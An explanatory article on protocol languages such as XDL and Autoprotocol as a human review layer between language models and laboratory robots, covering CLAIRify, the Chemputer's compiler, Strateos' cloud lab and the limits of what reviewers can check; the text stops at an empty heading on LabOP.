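# Human-readable protocol languages as a review step between language models and lab robots

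## How a written procedure becomes robot motion, and where people check it

Software controls laboratory robots as they carry out steps such as pipetting, weighing, heating and stirring. Some are liquid handlers, which move small volumes of liquid between plastic plates, and others are general-purpose arms that work with ordinary glassware. For a long time, a programmer or a scientist who had learned to program had to turn each experiment into instructions the robot could execute. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of this work from a description in plain English.

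A wrong instruction can ruin samples or combine the wrong chemicals, so a laboratory has good reason to have a person approve the instructions before the robot moves. That person could read the program that drives the robot. Alternatively, the language model could write a short text in a protocol language, a formal language whose statements are laboratory operations (add, stir, heat) rather than device movements. Software checks the text, a scientist reads and approves it, and other software translates it into device commands. Protocol languages include XDL (the Chemical Description Language) for chemistry and Autoprotocol for biology.

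### Four layers, one beaker

A robot-run experiment takes four forms in turn: the written procedure, the protocol in a protocol language, the robot code, and the movements of the devices. A kitchen chemistry experiment with CLAIRify, a University of Toronto system, shows all four. *Errors are Useful Prompts* (Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, 2023) introduced CLAIRify, in which a language model translates instructions into the protocol language XDL and a checking program returns any errors to the model. The team had a robot arm mix red cabbage juice, which changes colour with acidity, with baking soda, which turns the juice blue.

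The written procedure begins "Add 40 g of red cabbage solution into a beaker", then calls for 10 g of baking soda and ends with 10 seconds of stirring. Few real procedures are this exact. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that published methods are full of phrases like "overnight", "washed thoroughly" and "using the standard procedure", whose meaning depends on what people in that field or laboratory already know. Whoever translates "overnight" for a machine has to pick a number of hours, and a reviewer would want to see that number.

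The protocol comes next. A poster by Skreta, Yoshikawa and colleagues, *CLAIRify*, prints the XDL, and its procedure has three lines:

- `<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="red cabbage solution" amount="40 g"/>` gives the vessel, the substance and the mass.
- `<Add vessel="beaker" reagent="baking soda" amount="10 g"/>` has the same layout, although a powder pours quite differently from a liquid.
- `<Stir vessel="beaker" time="10 s"/>` sets a duration and leaves the speed open.

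These lines are device-agnostic, meaning they don't specify a particular machine, where the beaker stands, or how an arm should grip it. Their main attraction is that a chemist who has never seen XDL could probably still follow them.

Robot code is the program or command list that drives a particular machine. In the cabbage experiment, a planner generates it from the XDL. The planner, described in *Chemistry Lab Automation via Constrained Task and Motion Planning* (Yoshikawa, Li and colleagues, 2022), treats each step of the procedure as a goal and searches for a sequence of pick, move, place and pour actions that reaches it, along with a path for the arm. The commands go out through FrankaPy, a Python library for this make of arm. *A Modular Robotic Arm Control Stack for Research* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) lists the library's functions, which include `go_to_pose` and `open_gripper`.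 The following lines are an invented illustration of the baking soda step using those two functions.

```python
# Invented for illustration
arm.open_gripper()
arm.go_to_pose(x=0.412, y=-0.187, z=0.236, pitch=0.0, roll=0.0)
arm.close_gripper()
arm.go_to_pose(x=0.538, y=0.064, z=0.301, pitch=0.0, roll=0.0)
pour(joint=8, target_g=10.0, feedback=scale_1)
```

The zeros for pitch and roll keep the cup level as it moves, and the real planner holds the tilt within 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. Coordinates have replaced the words "baking soda," so a reviewer would need to know which cup stands there. The real system finds its vessels by printed markers and relies on the setup file for their contents. If someone has filled the soda cup with salt, a reviewer can't discover the mistake by reading any layer of the text.

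In the last step the arm moves, and Zhang and colleagues' software updates its commands a thousand times a second. Pouring is the hard part, because the scale reports the weight about three seconds late and poured powder cannot go back in the cup. The arm therefore pours as careful chemists do, tipping out a little and waiting before it tips again. *Large language models for chemistry robotics* (Yoshikawa, Skreta and colleagues, 2023), the journal article on CLAIRify, reports an average error of 2.1 g, or 8.8 per cent, in tests with salt. A simpler controller without the pauses was off by 24.1 per cent. The team did not measure baking soda, but if it pours like salt, an approved "10 g" could be off by one or two grams, and reading the protocol more carefully would not prevent that error.

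It also would not help with the failures in the 2022 planner paper, in which Yoshikawa and colleagues had a robot measure how much water dissolves a solid. When they switched off the step that corrects the plan during the run, five of nine attempts succeeded. In the other four, either the planner found no workable path, or the real bench differed from the planned one and the arm hit something.

### Compilers, verifiers and the form in between

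A compiler is software that translates a protocol into commands for particular hardware and rejects anything that breaks its rules. The planner does this in the cabbage experiment. A verifier only compares a generated protocol with fixed rules and returns a list of errors, which the model or a person must repair.

An intermediate representation is any structured form of the experiment between the written procedure and the robot code. XDL is one example, but others can be closer to the prose or to the machine code. *ProtoAct* (2026), a system for biology protocols, breaks the text into small physical subtasks, each with a condition that must hold before the next can start, and then maps them to robot functions. In *PRISM* (2026), the model writes a list of steps in YAML, a plain-text data format, and every step specifies a robot, an action and the action's arguments. The laboratory software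 MADSci checks that the required fields are present, that the robots exist in this laboratory, and that each robot can perform its action with those arguments. The protocol then goes through a trial in a virtual environment. A structured form is not necessarily readable, however. A program can easily check a PRISM file, but its steps are plate transfers and device operations, so a biologist reading it is working with something closer to robot code than a chemist reading XDL is.

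*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 survey, proposes that compilers give the reader not only a list of commands but also the values they filled in, the alternatives they rejected, and their errors. For example, if a procedure said to run a step "overnight", the reviewer might see that the compiler chose 16 hours and rejected 12.

### Valid, faithful, scientifically correct

A protocol is valid if it obeys the rules of its language, whether or not it describes the right experiment. In an invalid line shown on the CLAIRify poster, the model had written `quantity="40 g"` for the acetic acid where XDL requires `amount="40 g"`. The verifier needed no knowledge of chemistry to catch this, and it returned an error stating that "quantity" was not permissible there.

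A translation is faithful if it keeps every operation, quantity and condition of its source. Chemists write "(2 × 10 mL)" after a solvent to mean two separate washes of 10 mL each. Yoshikawa and colleagues found that CLAIRify's model often turned this into a single wash, usually of 10 mL and sometimes of 20 mL. When an instruction gave no wash volume, the model tended to enter 0 mL. Lines like these can be valid XDL. The verifier applies rules without interpreting the procedure, so a person has to compare the protocol with the original to notice a missing wash.

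A protocol is scientifically correct if the experiment it describes can achieve its purpose. The source protocol itself may fail this test. In *LabCompiler*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made test cases by introducing errors into sound biology protocols, for instance by changing an incubation at 37 °C to one at 4 °C, roughly the temperature of a refrigerator. An exact translation of the altered text produces what they call "valid code that faithfully implements a scientifically invalid experiment". Comparing the code with that text won't reveal the error because the two agree, so the reviewer has to know what the incubation is for.

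Even a protocol that meets all three criteria may be impossible to run on the available equipment. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* warns that a command with correct syntax can still violate a physical precondition or a safety limit.

Programs can already find invalid protocols easily, so people don't need to spend time looking for errors such as misspelled attributes. Human review is needed to catch bad science and translations that don't match the written procedure. Any comparison of how well people can review protocols and robot code should therefore use those two kinds of errors.

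### Asking for the robot code directly

Researchers first asked models for robot code because the models could write Python, which is much more common on the internet than XDL. When Skreta and colleagues told GPT-3 to convert instructions to XDL without describing the language, it mostly just reworded the instructions.

Inagaki, Kato and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation*, chose the OT-2, a liquid handler whose maker, Opentrons, publishes its Python documentation and sample scripts. They asked OpenAI's models for a script to replace the growth medium on cultured cells. A program ran each script through the Opentrons simulator and returned any error message to the model, for up to five attempts. With step-by-step instructions, GPT-4 produced a passing script on the first attempt in 13 of 22 sessions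 and within five attempts in 21. With a prompt that gave the goal but not the steps, it passed on the first attempt in 3 of 17 sessions and within five in 12. The older GPT-3.5 produced a passing script in 5 of 10 sessions with the detailed prompt and in 2 of 12 with the goal-only prompt.

Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the rates are out of date, but the study's definition of "success" still matters. A script succeeded if the simulator finished without an error, which is a test of validity. Inagaki and colleagues also tried a longer procedure, a cell viability test from Opentrons' own protocol library. The script ran without an error and counted as a success, but when they read it closely, they found that it had merely avoided the errors and did not carry out the operations in the instructions.

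The loose prompt raises a different problem for a reviewer, because GPT-4 had to fill in details that the prompt left out. It inferred that one of the two liquids was for rinsing the cells and the other was fresh medium. It also supplied the missing volumes, which Inagaki and colleagues judged biologically acceptable. A reviewer can't check such values against the prompt, so only someone who knows cell culture can judge whether they are suitable.

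That someone also has to be able to read the script. In Inagaki and colleagues' account, writing robot code takes an understanding of both biology and robotics, and the ability to picture what the robot will do. Checking it takes much the same. Here is another invented fragment, in the style of an OT-2 script, for changing the medium on a plate with six wells:

```python
# Invented for illustration
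for well in plate.wells()[:3]:
    pipette.transfer(1800, well, waste)
    pipette.transfer(2000, medium, well.top(-5))
```

The volumes are in microlitres, which the script does not state. `top(-5)` means five millimetres below the rim, and `[:3]` restricts the loop to the first three wells, so half the plate keeps its old medium. All of this is legal Python that a simulator would accept, and a cell biologist who does not program would likely miss it. The same reader would also have to confirm that a label elsewhere in the file, such as `corning_6_wellplate_16.8ml_flat`, matches the plate on the robot.

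### The claim, and what would test it

The argument for protocol languages as a review step is that scientists read a protocol faster than the equivalent robot code and catch more errors in it, and that a standard shared across laboratories increases both advantages.

In the CLAIRify article, Yoshikawa and colleagues assert something close to the first two parts. They write that an intermediate language lets users make sure the model has interpreted the instructions reasonably, while generating the robot program directly might make the result harder for people to interpret. They also acknowledge a limitation, since their arm can do things that XDL cannot express. They did not measure the benefit of using an intermediate language. Ten chemists marked errors in CLAIRify's XDL plans, which is decent evidence that chemists can read XDL, but they had no robot code to compare it with.

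Review speed would be fairly easy to test. A trial could give comparable scientists the same set of experiments, some as protocols and some as robot code, and time how long they take to approve or reject each one. To make the comparison fair, the scientists reading code should have the simulator they would use in practice. The trial would also have to check whether the decisions were correct, because reviewers can save time by skimming.

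To measure error-catching, the experimenters would plant known mistakes and count how many each group finds, along with the false alarms. Li and colleagues built a test set of 2,000 damaged protocols, divided equally among swapped values or reagents, deleted steps, contradictions between distant steps, and vague wording. They built it to score software, but people could work through a sample. A compiler can also introduce an error after the scientist has approved the protocol. Someone reading the protocol never sees that error, whereas someone reading the robot code might. The trial should therefore count how many errors reach the robot under each arrangement, because scoring only the mistakes visible in the text would make protocol review look more effective than it is.

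The benefit of a common standard is the hardest part to test, because it involves more than one laboratory. A study could ask scientists to review protocols from unfamiliar groups, written for unfamiliar machines, and compare the speed and accuracy of those who had learned a single language with those who met a new language at each laboratory. Adoption figures would be much easier to collect, but they wouldn't show whether a language makes protocols easier to check, because a language can spread simply because a popular robot requires it.

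## XDL and how the Chemputer turns it into hardware commands

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow, not the CLAIRify team in Toronto, developed XDL. They designed it for the Chemputer, a synthesis robot that connects standard laboratory equipment (flasks, a filter, a separating vessel, a rotary evaporator) with flexible tubing. A row of pumps and valves, which the group calls the backbone, moves liquids between the pieces of equipment.

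At first the Chemputer accepted only low-level hardware instructions, so someone who knew both programming and the robot had to translate each published synthesis by hand. Mehr, Craven and colleagues (2020) describe that work as laborious and error-prone in *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution of the chemical synthesis literature*. They wanted a language closer to the one chemists use in their papers. Their version of XDL has 44 kinds of step, with names like Add, Separate and Evaporate.

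### Reading an XDL file

An XDL file has a hardware section for the vessels, a reagents section for the substances, and a procedure section for the steps. Each step has attributes such as the vessel, the amount, the temperature and the time. This short example makes alum crystals by cooling a saturated solution, a common school experiment:

```xml
<!-- Invented for illustration -->
<Synthesis>
  <Hardware>
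    <Component id="filter" type="filter"/>
  </Hardware>
  <Reagents>
    <Reagent name="saturated alum solution"/>
    <Reagent name="water"/>
  </Reagents>
  <Procedure>
    <Add vessel="filter" reagent="saturated alum solution" amount="40 mL"/>
    <HeatChill vessel="filter" temp="5 °C" time="60 min"/>
    <Filter vessel="filter"/>
    <WashSolid vessel="filter" solvent="water" amount="5 mL"/>
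    <Dry vessel="filter" time="60 min"/>
  </Procedure>
</Synthesis>
```

The `Component` line introduces one vessel. Its `id` is the name the rest of the file uses for it, and its `type` is the kind of equipment the robot needs. On the Chemputer, a filter is a jacketed vessel with a filter plate near the bottom, so the robot can heat, cool and stir a mixture there before draining it. A laboratory with three filters could use any of them, because the file doesn't specify which one.

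The two `Reagent` lines tell the chemist which bottles to fill. They also let a program check that the procedure uses only declared reagents. But the file can't show what is actually in a bottle.

The procedure starts by putting 40 mL of the solution in the filter. `HeatChill` brings it to 5 °C and holds it there for an hour while crystals form. `Filter` draws off the liquid, `WashSolid` rinses the crystals with 5 mL of water, and `Dry` takes another hour. A chemist who can't program might still object to the wash line because it gives no temperature. Alum dissolves better in warm water, so water at room temperature would dissolve some of the product.

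*Chemputation and the Standardization of Chemical Informatics* (Hammer, Leonov and colleagues, 2021) describes XDL as simple and easy for both people and machines to read. That seems fair for a list like this one, but it is the developers' judgement of their own language rather than a measurement.

### From a published procedure to a corrected protocol

Writing a long synthesis in XDL by hand is tedious, so Mehr and colleagues built SynthReader, which translates published procedures into XDL. It uses fixed rules almost entirely, because the team knew of no large collection of labelled procedures for training a model, and chemists write procedures in such regular language that rules looked feasible. Skreta and colleagues later used SynthReader as the baseline when they tested CLAIRify.

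In the sentence "Water (50 mL) was added dropwise over 30 minutes," SynthReader labels "water (50 mL)" as the subject, "added" as the action, and "dropwise over 30 minutes" as a modifier of the action. It then combines the three into one operation and converts that into an XDL step. It assigns the labels by comparing the text with 16,582 patterns, most of which it generates from smaller fragments.

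Reagent names need a different method because nobody could list them all. SynthReader first looks for known names, then breaks any other candidate into pieces of two to four letters. It compares how often each piece appears in chemical names with how often it appears in ordinary English. If the pieces together look enough like a chemical name, SynthReader labels the phrase as a reagent.

Published procedures also leave out many of the vessels. According to the group's patent application, *Automated Chemical Synthesis Platform* (2023), the software assumes that a single reaction mixture moves through a series of vessels. Some steps require a particular vessel, such as a filter for filtration. The software chooses the other vessels using rules based on the neighbouring steps, and adds a transfer wherever the vessel changes. These guesses appear in the XDL, where a chemist can check them.

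The chemist does this in ChemIDE, an editor that shows each step as an English sentence. In "Dry contents of reactor for 1 h", for example, the chemist can change "reactor" or "1 h", and the XDL changes to match. ChemIDE can also show the XDL itself. The software can point out phrases in the original text that it did not use, which can reveal typing errors such as "healted".

An expert chemist corrects the code before compilation. Mehr and colleagues write that the output of any such translator "cannot be blindly trusted", and the Cronin Group's *Universal Language to Program the Chemputer*, a news item about the paper, also describes the chemist checking the code for errors before the robot runs it.

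Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, shows what the chemist has to check. The patent application prints both the published procedure and the 23 plain-English steps that the software made from it. Several of the steps contain details that the published text lacks:

| Published wording | Plain-English steps | What the chemist has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| "stirred thoroughly" with cold water | Cool to 10 °C, add the water, stir for 60 minutes at 250 | Whether an hour is right, and what unit the 250 is in |
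| "refluxed for one hour" | Heat to 110.6 °C for 60 minutes | Whether the boiling point of toluene suits a mixture of toluene and another liquid |
| Add sodium hydroxide "in portions", below 20 °C | Cool to 10 °C, then add 20 mL | Whether the mixture stays cool if it all goes in during one step |

The 110.6 °C is the boiling point of the solvent added last, which the software uses when a procedure calls for reflux (steady boiling) and the vessel holds several solvents. A chemist can see that number and disagree with it, but would have to check the original text to notice that the words "in portions" are missing.

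One word in the published procedure could have led the robot to discard some of the product. Near the end, the chemist rinses the organic layer with water to recover lidocaine that has moved into the water. The published text calls this washing, but the software treats washing as a step that leaves the product in the organic layer. According to the patent application, the group changed "washed" to "extracted" to show that the product was now in the water. However, Mehr and colleagues write in the *Science* paper that they used the unmodified procedure. The paper gives a yield of 53 per cent, and the patent application gives 43 to 53 per cent over three attempts.

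The group ran 12 published syntheses on the Chemputer, including the oxidising agent Dess-Martin periodinane (52 per cent yield) and the fluorinating agent AlkylFluor (23 per cent over five steps). Both needed edits to the published procedures that only a chemist would have known to make. For Dess-Martin periodinane, the group joined procedures from separate papers and cut a drying time from 16 hours to 2, because the next step needed moist material. For AlkylFluor, they added the phrase "gummy precipitate" to the text, which made the software draw off less solvent during filtration and kept the filter from clogging.

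Mehr and colleagues also write that ChemIDE makes errors "trivial to spot and amend". Their benchmark measured how accurately SynthReader translated 42 published procedures before and after someone revised the wording, not how many errors a chemist would catch.

### Matching the protocol to a robot

The compiler needs a hardware graph, a file describing the robot, because the XDL file alone does not contain enough information to move any liquid. Hammer and colleagues describe the modules as the nodes of the graph and the routes between them as the edges. An edge can be a pipe or the path of a robot arm. Rohrbach, Šiaučiulis and colleagues (2022) explain in *Digitization and validation of a chemical synthesis literature database in the ChemPU* that each node also holds details such as its device's network address and temperature limits. ChemPU, short for Chemical Processing Unit, is another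 name for the Chemputer.

The Chempiler combines the two files. The review *General-Purpose Models for the Chemical Sciences* describes it as a chemical compiler that turns XDL into instructions for a particular laboratory layout. (The group's own software list has separate packages for XDL, for its Chemputer version and for the Chempiler, but a reviewer can treat them as one compiler.)

The patent application divides compilation into nine stages. The compiler first finds the waste container, vacuum line, valve and gas supply nearest to each node. It checks that the graph has the equipment and reagent flasks that the protocol needs, then replaces each abstract vessel with a real one. Next it adds what the XDL left out, such as waste containers and cleaning steps, and takes any volumes it needs from the graph. It then removes unnecessary cleaning and switches off stirrers in empty vessels.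 Finally, it logs any warnings and reports whether the protocol is ready to run.

For the alum protocol, the single `Add` line might become something like this:

```text
(Invented for illustration)
set stirrer of filter_1 to default speed
valve_2 to flask_water;         pump_2 draws 10 mL
valve_2 to filter_1 (bottom);   pump_2 pushes 10 mL
valve_2 to flask_alum;          pump_2 draws 20 mL
valve_2 to filter_1 (top);      pump_2 pushes 20 mL
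valve_2 to flask_alum;          pump_2 draws 20 mL
valve_2 to filter_1 (top);      pump_2 pushes 20 mL
valve_2 to flask_water;         pump_2 draws 5 mL
valve_2 to waste_2;             pump_2 pushes 5 mL
```

Only the middle eight of these 17 commands add the alum solution. The 10 mL of water fills the space under the filter plate so that the solution doesn't run straight through. The last 5 mL rinses the backbone for the next liquid.

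Real procedures expand at a similar rate. Rohrbach and colleagues report an average of 20 XDL steps and 266 operations per procedure, or about 13 operations per step. Expansion also involves deciding what a step means. In Mehr and colleagues' example, a Recrystallize step becomes heating, stirring and cooling, and the compiler applies the recrystallisation time to the cooling. A reader who thought that time covered the whole step would have approved a slightly different procedure from the one the robot runs.

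The result is an executable `.xdlexe` file. It contains a hash of the hardware graph (a short code that changes if the graph changes) and runs only on a controller linked to that graph. This prevents a file compiled for one layout from running on a robot with another. This check can't detect a difference between the graph and the actual bench, so the chemist still has to connect each bottle to the correct position.

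### Running the same protocol again

Since the XDL file describes the chemistry and the graph describes the robot, the same protocol should work on any robot with suitable equipment. Mehr and colleagues tested this by making a metal-oxide cluster on a second robot in their laboratory, one with a completely different instruction set. That robot could not heat or filter, so it could run only some of the Chemputer's protocols. The software flagged the steps the robot could not perform.

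Rohrbach and colleagues worked at a larger scale, translating 103 reactions into XDL and successfully running 53 of them across seven Chemputers. Yields were generally comparable to the published ones, but only after adjustments. Many of the procedures came from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal that has independent chemists repeat each procedure before publication, and even these needed some development. The team aimed to make the right molecule rather than to translate each procedure exactly. A reviewer comparing a final protocol with its source would therefore find deliberate differences, and would need the record of failed attempts in the group's database to understand them.

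They write that once someone has encoded a successful process, later users with compatible hardware can expect identical results. Their own repeat test came close to this, with one reaction succeeding in 10 of 12 runs, at an average yield of 94 per cent and a minimum of 89. In both failures, the robot misidentified the boundary between two layers of liquid, an error that no one could have predicted by reading the protocol.

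In the widest test of XDL, reported in *Universal Chemical Programming Language for Robotic Synthesis Repeatability* (2024), Rauschen, Guy and colleagues completed three synthesis projects with protocols that moved between different robots, laboratories and countries, according to the Cronin Group. A successful repeat in another laboratory is good evidence that a file contains enough information for another machine to run it, but much weaker evidence that a chemist there can check the file quickly, because the robot can follow a protocol that nobody there has read.

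### Templates, loops and conditions

The protocols so far are mostly lists that a chemist can read once from top to bottom. More recent versions of XDL can do more, but they take more effort to read.

Šiaučiulis, Knittl-Frank and colleagues (2024), in *Reaction blueprints and logical control flow for parallelized chiral synthesis*, added blueprints, reusable templates with blanks for the reagents and conditions. They made three related catalysts from largely the same blueprints, in yields of 46 to 77 per cent. A laboratory can check a blueprint carefully once and afterwards review mainly what users enter in the blanks. If a user leaves a blank empty, the blueprint can supply a default value.

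However, a blueprint gives amounts relative to the main starting material, and the software calculates the volumes from the properties in the reagents section:

volume = scale × equivalents × molar mass ÷ density

Equivalents are the number of reagent molecules per molecule of starting material. With two equivalents of ethanol on a 0.1 mol scale, the robot adds 0.1 × 2 × 46.07 ÷ 0.789, or 11.7 mL. If someone mistypes the density of 0.789 g/mL as 0.879, the robot adds 10.5 mL, but every line of the procedure stays the same, so the reviewer has to check the reagents section as carefully as the steps.

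Šiaučiulis and colleagues also introduced loops that match reagents by their properties. One nested loop combined two aldehydes with two nitrostyrenes and produced four products in a single run of nearly 28 hours. Such a loop is short to write, but the reader has to work out which experiments it will generate. They added parallel queues too, so the robot can purify one batch while the next is reacting. The protocol then lists what must finish before each operation can start, without fixing the exact order.

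Gahler, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Operational Universality through a Turing Complete Chemputer*, added conditions based on sensors. A new Measure step compares a reading with a set value and stores the answer as true or false. Later steps can depend on that answer, so the robot might stop a reaction if the mixture has turned red and otherwise move it to another vessel. Here is a simple loop in that style:

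```xml
<!-- Invented for illustration -->
<Repeat condition="not clear">
  <Add vessel="reactor" reagent="water" amount="5 mL"/>
  <Stir vessel="reactor" time="2 min"/>
  <Measure step_id="clear" vessel="reactor"
           quantity="turbidity" comparison="below" value="10"/>
</Repeat>
```

The loop adds water until a solid has dissolved and the liquid is clear. It would be useful for measuring solubility, and each line is as readable as before, but a reviewer can't tell how much water the robot will add. The robot may add 10 mL to dissolve sugar, but with sand the liquid may never become clear, and the robot will keep adding water until something else stops it.

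Conditions can also make a run safer. Gahler and colleagues describe "watchdog" routines that respond to faults. If a temperature reading goes out of range, the robot can pause, restart the temperature controller and test it again. If that fails, it notifies the operator. A fixed list is easier to read, but it can't express such routines.

To show how general the new XDL is, the team used it to build a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. The Chemputer version used a row of eight vials as the tape and coloured liquids as the symbols. A camera read the symbols and pumps wrote them. The machine added 5 and 3 in binary and got 8. A language that can simulate any Turing machine is Turing complete, meaning it can express any computation, given enough time and materials.

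This generality makes review harder, and better formatting can't fix that. A protocol with ten independent yes-or-no conditions can have 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different runs. Loops multiply the number further. A loop that runs one to five times, with one yes-or-no decision on each pass, has 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 possible runs. XDL has a simulation mode for final checks, but simulating a branching protocol requires made-up sensor readings, and each set tests only one run.

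There is also a limit on what any program can check in advance. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The same limit applies to questions a chemist would care about, such as whether an XDL protocol will ever reach a step that adds acid. Someone could write a protocol that simulates an arbitrary computation and adds the acid only when the computation finishes. A checker that could always answer the chemist's question could therefore also determine whether any computation stops, which Turing showed to be impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every non-trivial question about what a program computes.

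This limit is less severe in practice. A checker can still prove properties of particular protocols, and most laboratory protocols are simple. A laboratory could also require a maximum count for every loop, which would make the number of paths finite. The theorem strictly concerns an idealised Chemputer, since the real one has limited vials and reagents, as Gahler and colleagues acknowledge.

Gahler and colleagues argue that the halting problem is easier in chemistry because reactions eventually slow until no change is detectable. Supervising software can then end the run with time-outs, stability checks or limits on reagents. These measures keep the robot from waiting forever, but they don't establish that the mixture is safe or useful when the run ends, so the reviewer would still have to consider what is in the vessel after a time-out.

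### What the compiler adds after approval

Even when an XDL protocol is a straight list of steps, the robot does more than the chemist has approved. Mehr and colleagues have the expert correct the XDL before compilation, so that check doesn't cover what the compiler adds. The Cronin Group's usage example for the XDL software loads a protocol, compiles it and runs it without pausing for a person to read the compiled version. The compiler's warnings would help a chemist who read the log, but the compiler may not warn about a choice it makes that breaks no rule.

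One of these additions is the route each liquid takes. The XDL shows that alum solution goes into the filter, but not which valves and tubes it passes through or what was in them before. To prevent contamination, the compiler inserts a cleaning step after liquid transfers. It cleans with the solvent involved in the transfer if that is a common one, and otherwise with the last common solvent in the procedure. If the next step calls for a different solvent, it cleans again with that one. Rohrbach and colleagues' version also lets users define their own cleaning routine. These rules are sensible, but a chemist still can't confirm from the XDL that no water will reach a moisture-sensitive reagent.

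In the lidocaine steps, the XDL also lists the destination of one waste layer as "None", and the compiler later chooses a container. Someone checking for wastes that should not mix would need to know which liquids share a bottle. The XDL also omits the space under the filter plate, which the compiler may fill with solvent or inert gas before the experiment begins. Stirrers start at a default speed unless a step sets another.

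Quantities can also change. The software automatically scaled the lidocaine synthesis up by 50%, but the plain-English steps in the patent application give the original volumes. A chemist who read only those steps would have approved 15 mL of acetic acid for a run that used 22.5 mL.

The compiled file contains all of these details, so a careful reviewer could read that too. But it has about 13 operations for every XDL step and applies to only one arrangement of one robot. If someone moved a flask to a different valve, the laboratory would have to update the graph and recompile the protocol, and the reviewer would have a new file to read.

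## Autoprotocol and later languages for biology and cloud labs

A chemical synthesis might use a handful of vessels, but a biology experiment often repeats a few simple operations across a plate with 96 or 384 small wells. A file that lists every well can therefore be very long even when the experiment is easy to describe.

Biologists have had protocol languages since at least 2010, when *Biocoder* introduced one. Autoprotocol came later from Transcriptic, a company that afterwards became Strateos. The company ran a cloud lab, an automated laboratory that carries out experiments customers submit over the internet.

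### Containers first, then instructions

An Autoprotocol file uses JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as names and values. The `refs` part lists the containers and what should happen to each one afterwards. The `instructions` part lists the operations in order, with names like `seal`, `spin` and `incubate`. This simplified example puts blue dye in one well of a plate:

```text
(Invented for illustration)
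{
  "refs": {
    "dye":   {"new": "micro-1.5", "discard": true},
    "plate": {"new": "96-flat", "discard": true}
  },
  "instructions": [
    {
      "op": "liquid_handle",
      "locations": [
        {"location": "dye/0", "transports": [{"volume": "-50:microliter"}]},
        {"location": "plate/0", "transports": [{"volume": "50:microliter"}]}
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The minus sign means that the robot draws 50 µL from the dye tube, which it then releases into the plate. Autoprotocol numbers wells row by row from zero, so `plate/0` is the well biologists call A1, and `plate/12` is B1.

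The instruction takes seven lines, so filling a 96-well plate one well at a time would take 672. If every bracket had its own line, as in the files that Autoprotocol's software prints, the full plate would take 2,016. A reviewer looking for one wrong well number would have to read 96 nearly identical blocks.

Bartley, Beal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Building an Open Representation for Biological Protocols* that an Autoprotocol operation can address only one location at a time, so a protocol has to name every well. The language also has no loops or branches. This makes protocols longer, but the reader doesn't have to work out the many possible runs that a short loop can stand for in newer versions of XDL.

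Robot code can be much shorter than the same procedure in a protocol language. In Opentrons' *Complex Liquid Handling*, an old page of documentation for its pipetting robots, a single `transfer` line picks up a tip, draws the liquid, releases it and throws the tip away. Opentrons recommends the command because it makes a script easier to read and edit. A protocol language describes laboratory operations, but that doesn't help much if it describes each one 96 times, so a biologist might well prefer the robot code for this task.

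### The Python or the JSON

Few people would want to type all this JSON. A visual tool called Wet Lab Accelerator could generate it, and Autoprotocol has a Python library that does the same. With the library, two lines are enough for three wells:

```python
# Invented for illustration
for well in range(3):
    p.transfer(dye.well(0), plate.well(well), "50:microliter")
```

Changing the 3 to 96 fills the whole plate. The reviewer can read either the Python or the JSON. The Python is short and shows the pattern, but the reader has to know that `range(3)` means wells 0, 1 and 2. A longer script might calculate the volumes or load them from a spreadsheet, so they wouldn't appear in the code. The JSON contains every volume and well, and it is what the laboratory receives.

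Strateos seems to have wanted people to read the Python. In its account of a project with the drug company Amgen, Strateos calls the Python version auditable and the JSON version unambiguous. It also describes Autoprotocol there as readable by humans and machines, but reports no test with human readers.

A sensible reviewer would probably read the Python to understand the plan and use a program to calculate from the JSON what ends up in each well. Some details would still be missing, because the library lets a protocol leave settings to the laboratory's defaults. For example, an instruction to spin a plate at 1,000 times gravity for a minute leaves the braking to whoever set up the centrifuge.

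The choice matters more when a language model writes the protocol. A model asked for Autoprotocol would most likely write the shorter, more familiar Python. The scientist would then have to read code again, although its commands would at least describe laboratory operations.

It is unclear how well language models write Autoprotocol, because very little published work has them do so. Researchers have instead tested models on XDL and Opentrons scripts, or designed new languages such as BPL, the compiler-checked language in *Towards autonomous biology*. There are no error rates for Autoprotocol to compare with those for CLAIRify or GPT-4's Opentrons scripts.

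### One assay in a cloud lab

The Amgen project, which Strateos first presented as a conference poster in 2020, shows how an experiment moves through a cloud lab. Amgen's chemists made new drug candidates every week and needed the same assay, or laboratory test, run on each batch.

Before the first run, Strateos converted the written assay into Python code that generated the Autoprotocol. Amgen's scientists then submitted runs through a web page. Strateos' software managed the Autoprotocol, scheduled the work and controlled the devices. Robots in Menlo Park, California, carried out the runs. The results went back to the web page and directly into Amgen's analysis software.

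Because the assay changed little from week to week, one careful review could have covered many runs. Strateos doesn't describe such a review, and the checks it reports in detail came after the robots had finished.

One was a standard measure of assay quality called Z-prime, which compares wells that should give a strong signal with wells that should give a weak one:

Z′ = 1 − 3 × (SD of strong wells + SD of weak wells) ÷ (difference between their averages)

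SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the wells vary. If the strong wells average 100, the weak wells average 20 and both have an SD of 4, then Z′ is 1 − 3 × 8 ÷ 80, or 0.7. Strateos used 32 control wells per plate and required a Z′ above 0.5, which more than 98 per cent of runs achieved. It also tested compounds of known strength and accepted a run only if the result was within a factor of three of the historical average.

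In the first phase of the project, 85 per cent of experiments passed on the first attempt. After improvements to the assay, 97 per cent did. The median time from receiving the compounds to obtaining valid data was 5.7 hours.

These results show that Autoprotocol worked for routine commercial research. Control wells can reveal a blocked pipette or a bad reagent, but not that the protocol swapped two of the test compounds. The controls would look normal while each compound got the other's result, so someone would have to find the mistake by reading the protocol.

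It is unclear whether anyone still runs experiments this way. In July 2026, API Evangelist's *Transcriptic*, a profile in a directory of software interfaces, described the company as operating under the name Strateos after a merger with 3Scan and offering an interface that accepts experiments in Autoprotocol. But the directory compiles its profiles from what companies publish online, so the entry is weak evidence that the company's robots still run experiments. The format itself remains usable in 2026, since the Python library is still available to download and newer software can still produce Autoprotocol files.

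### LabOP: one model, several texts

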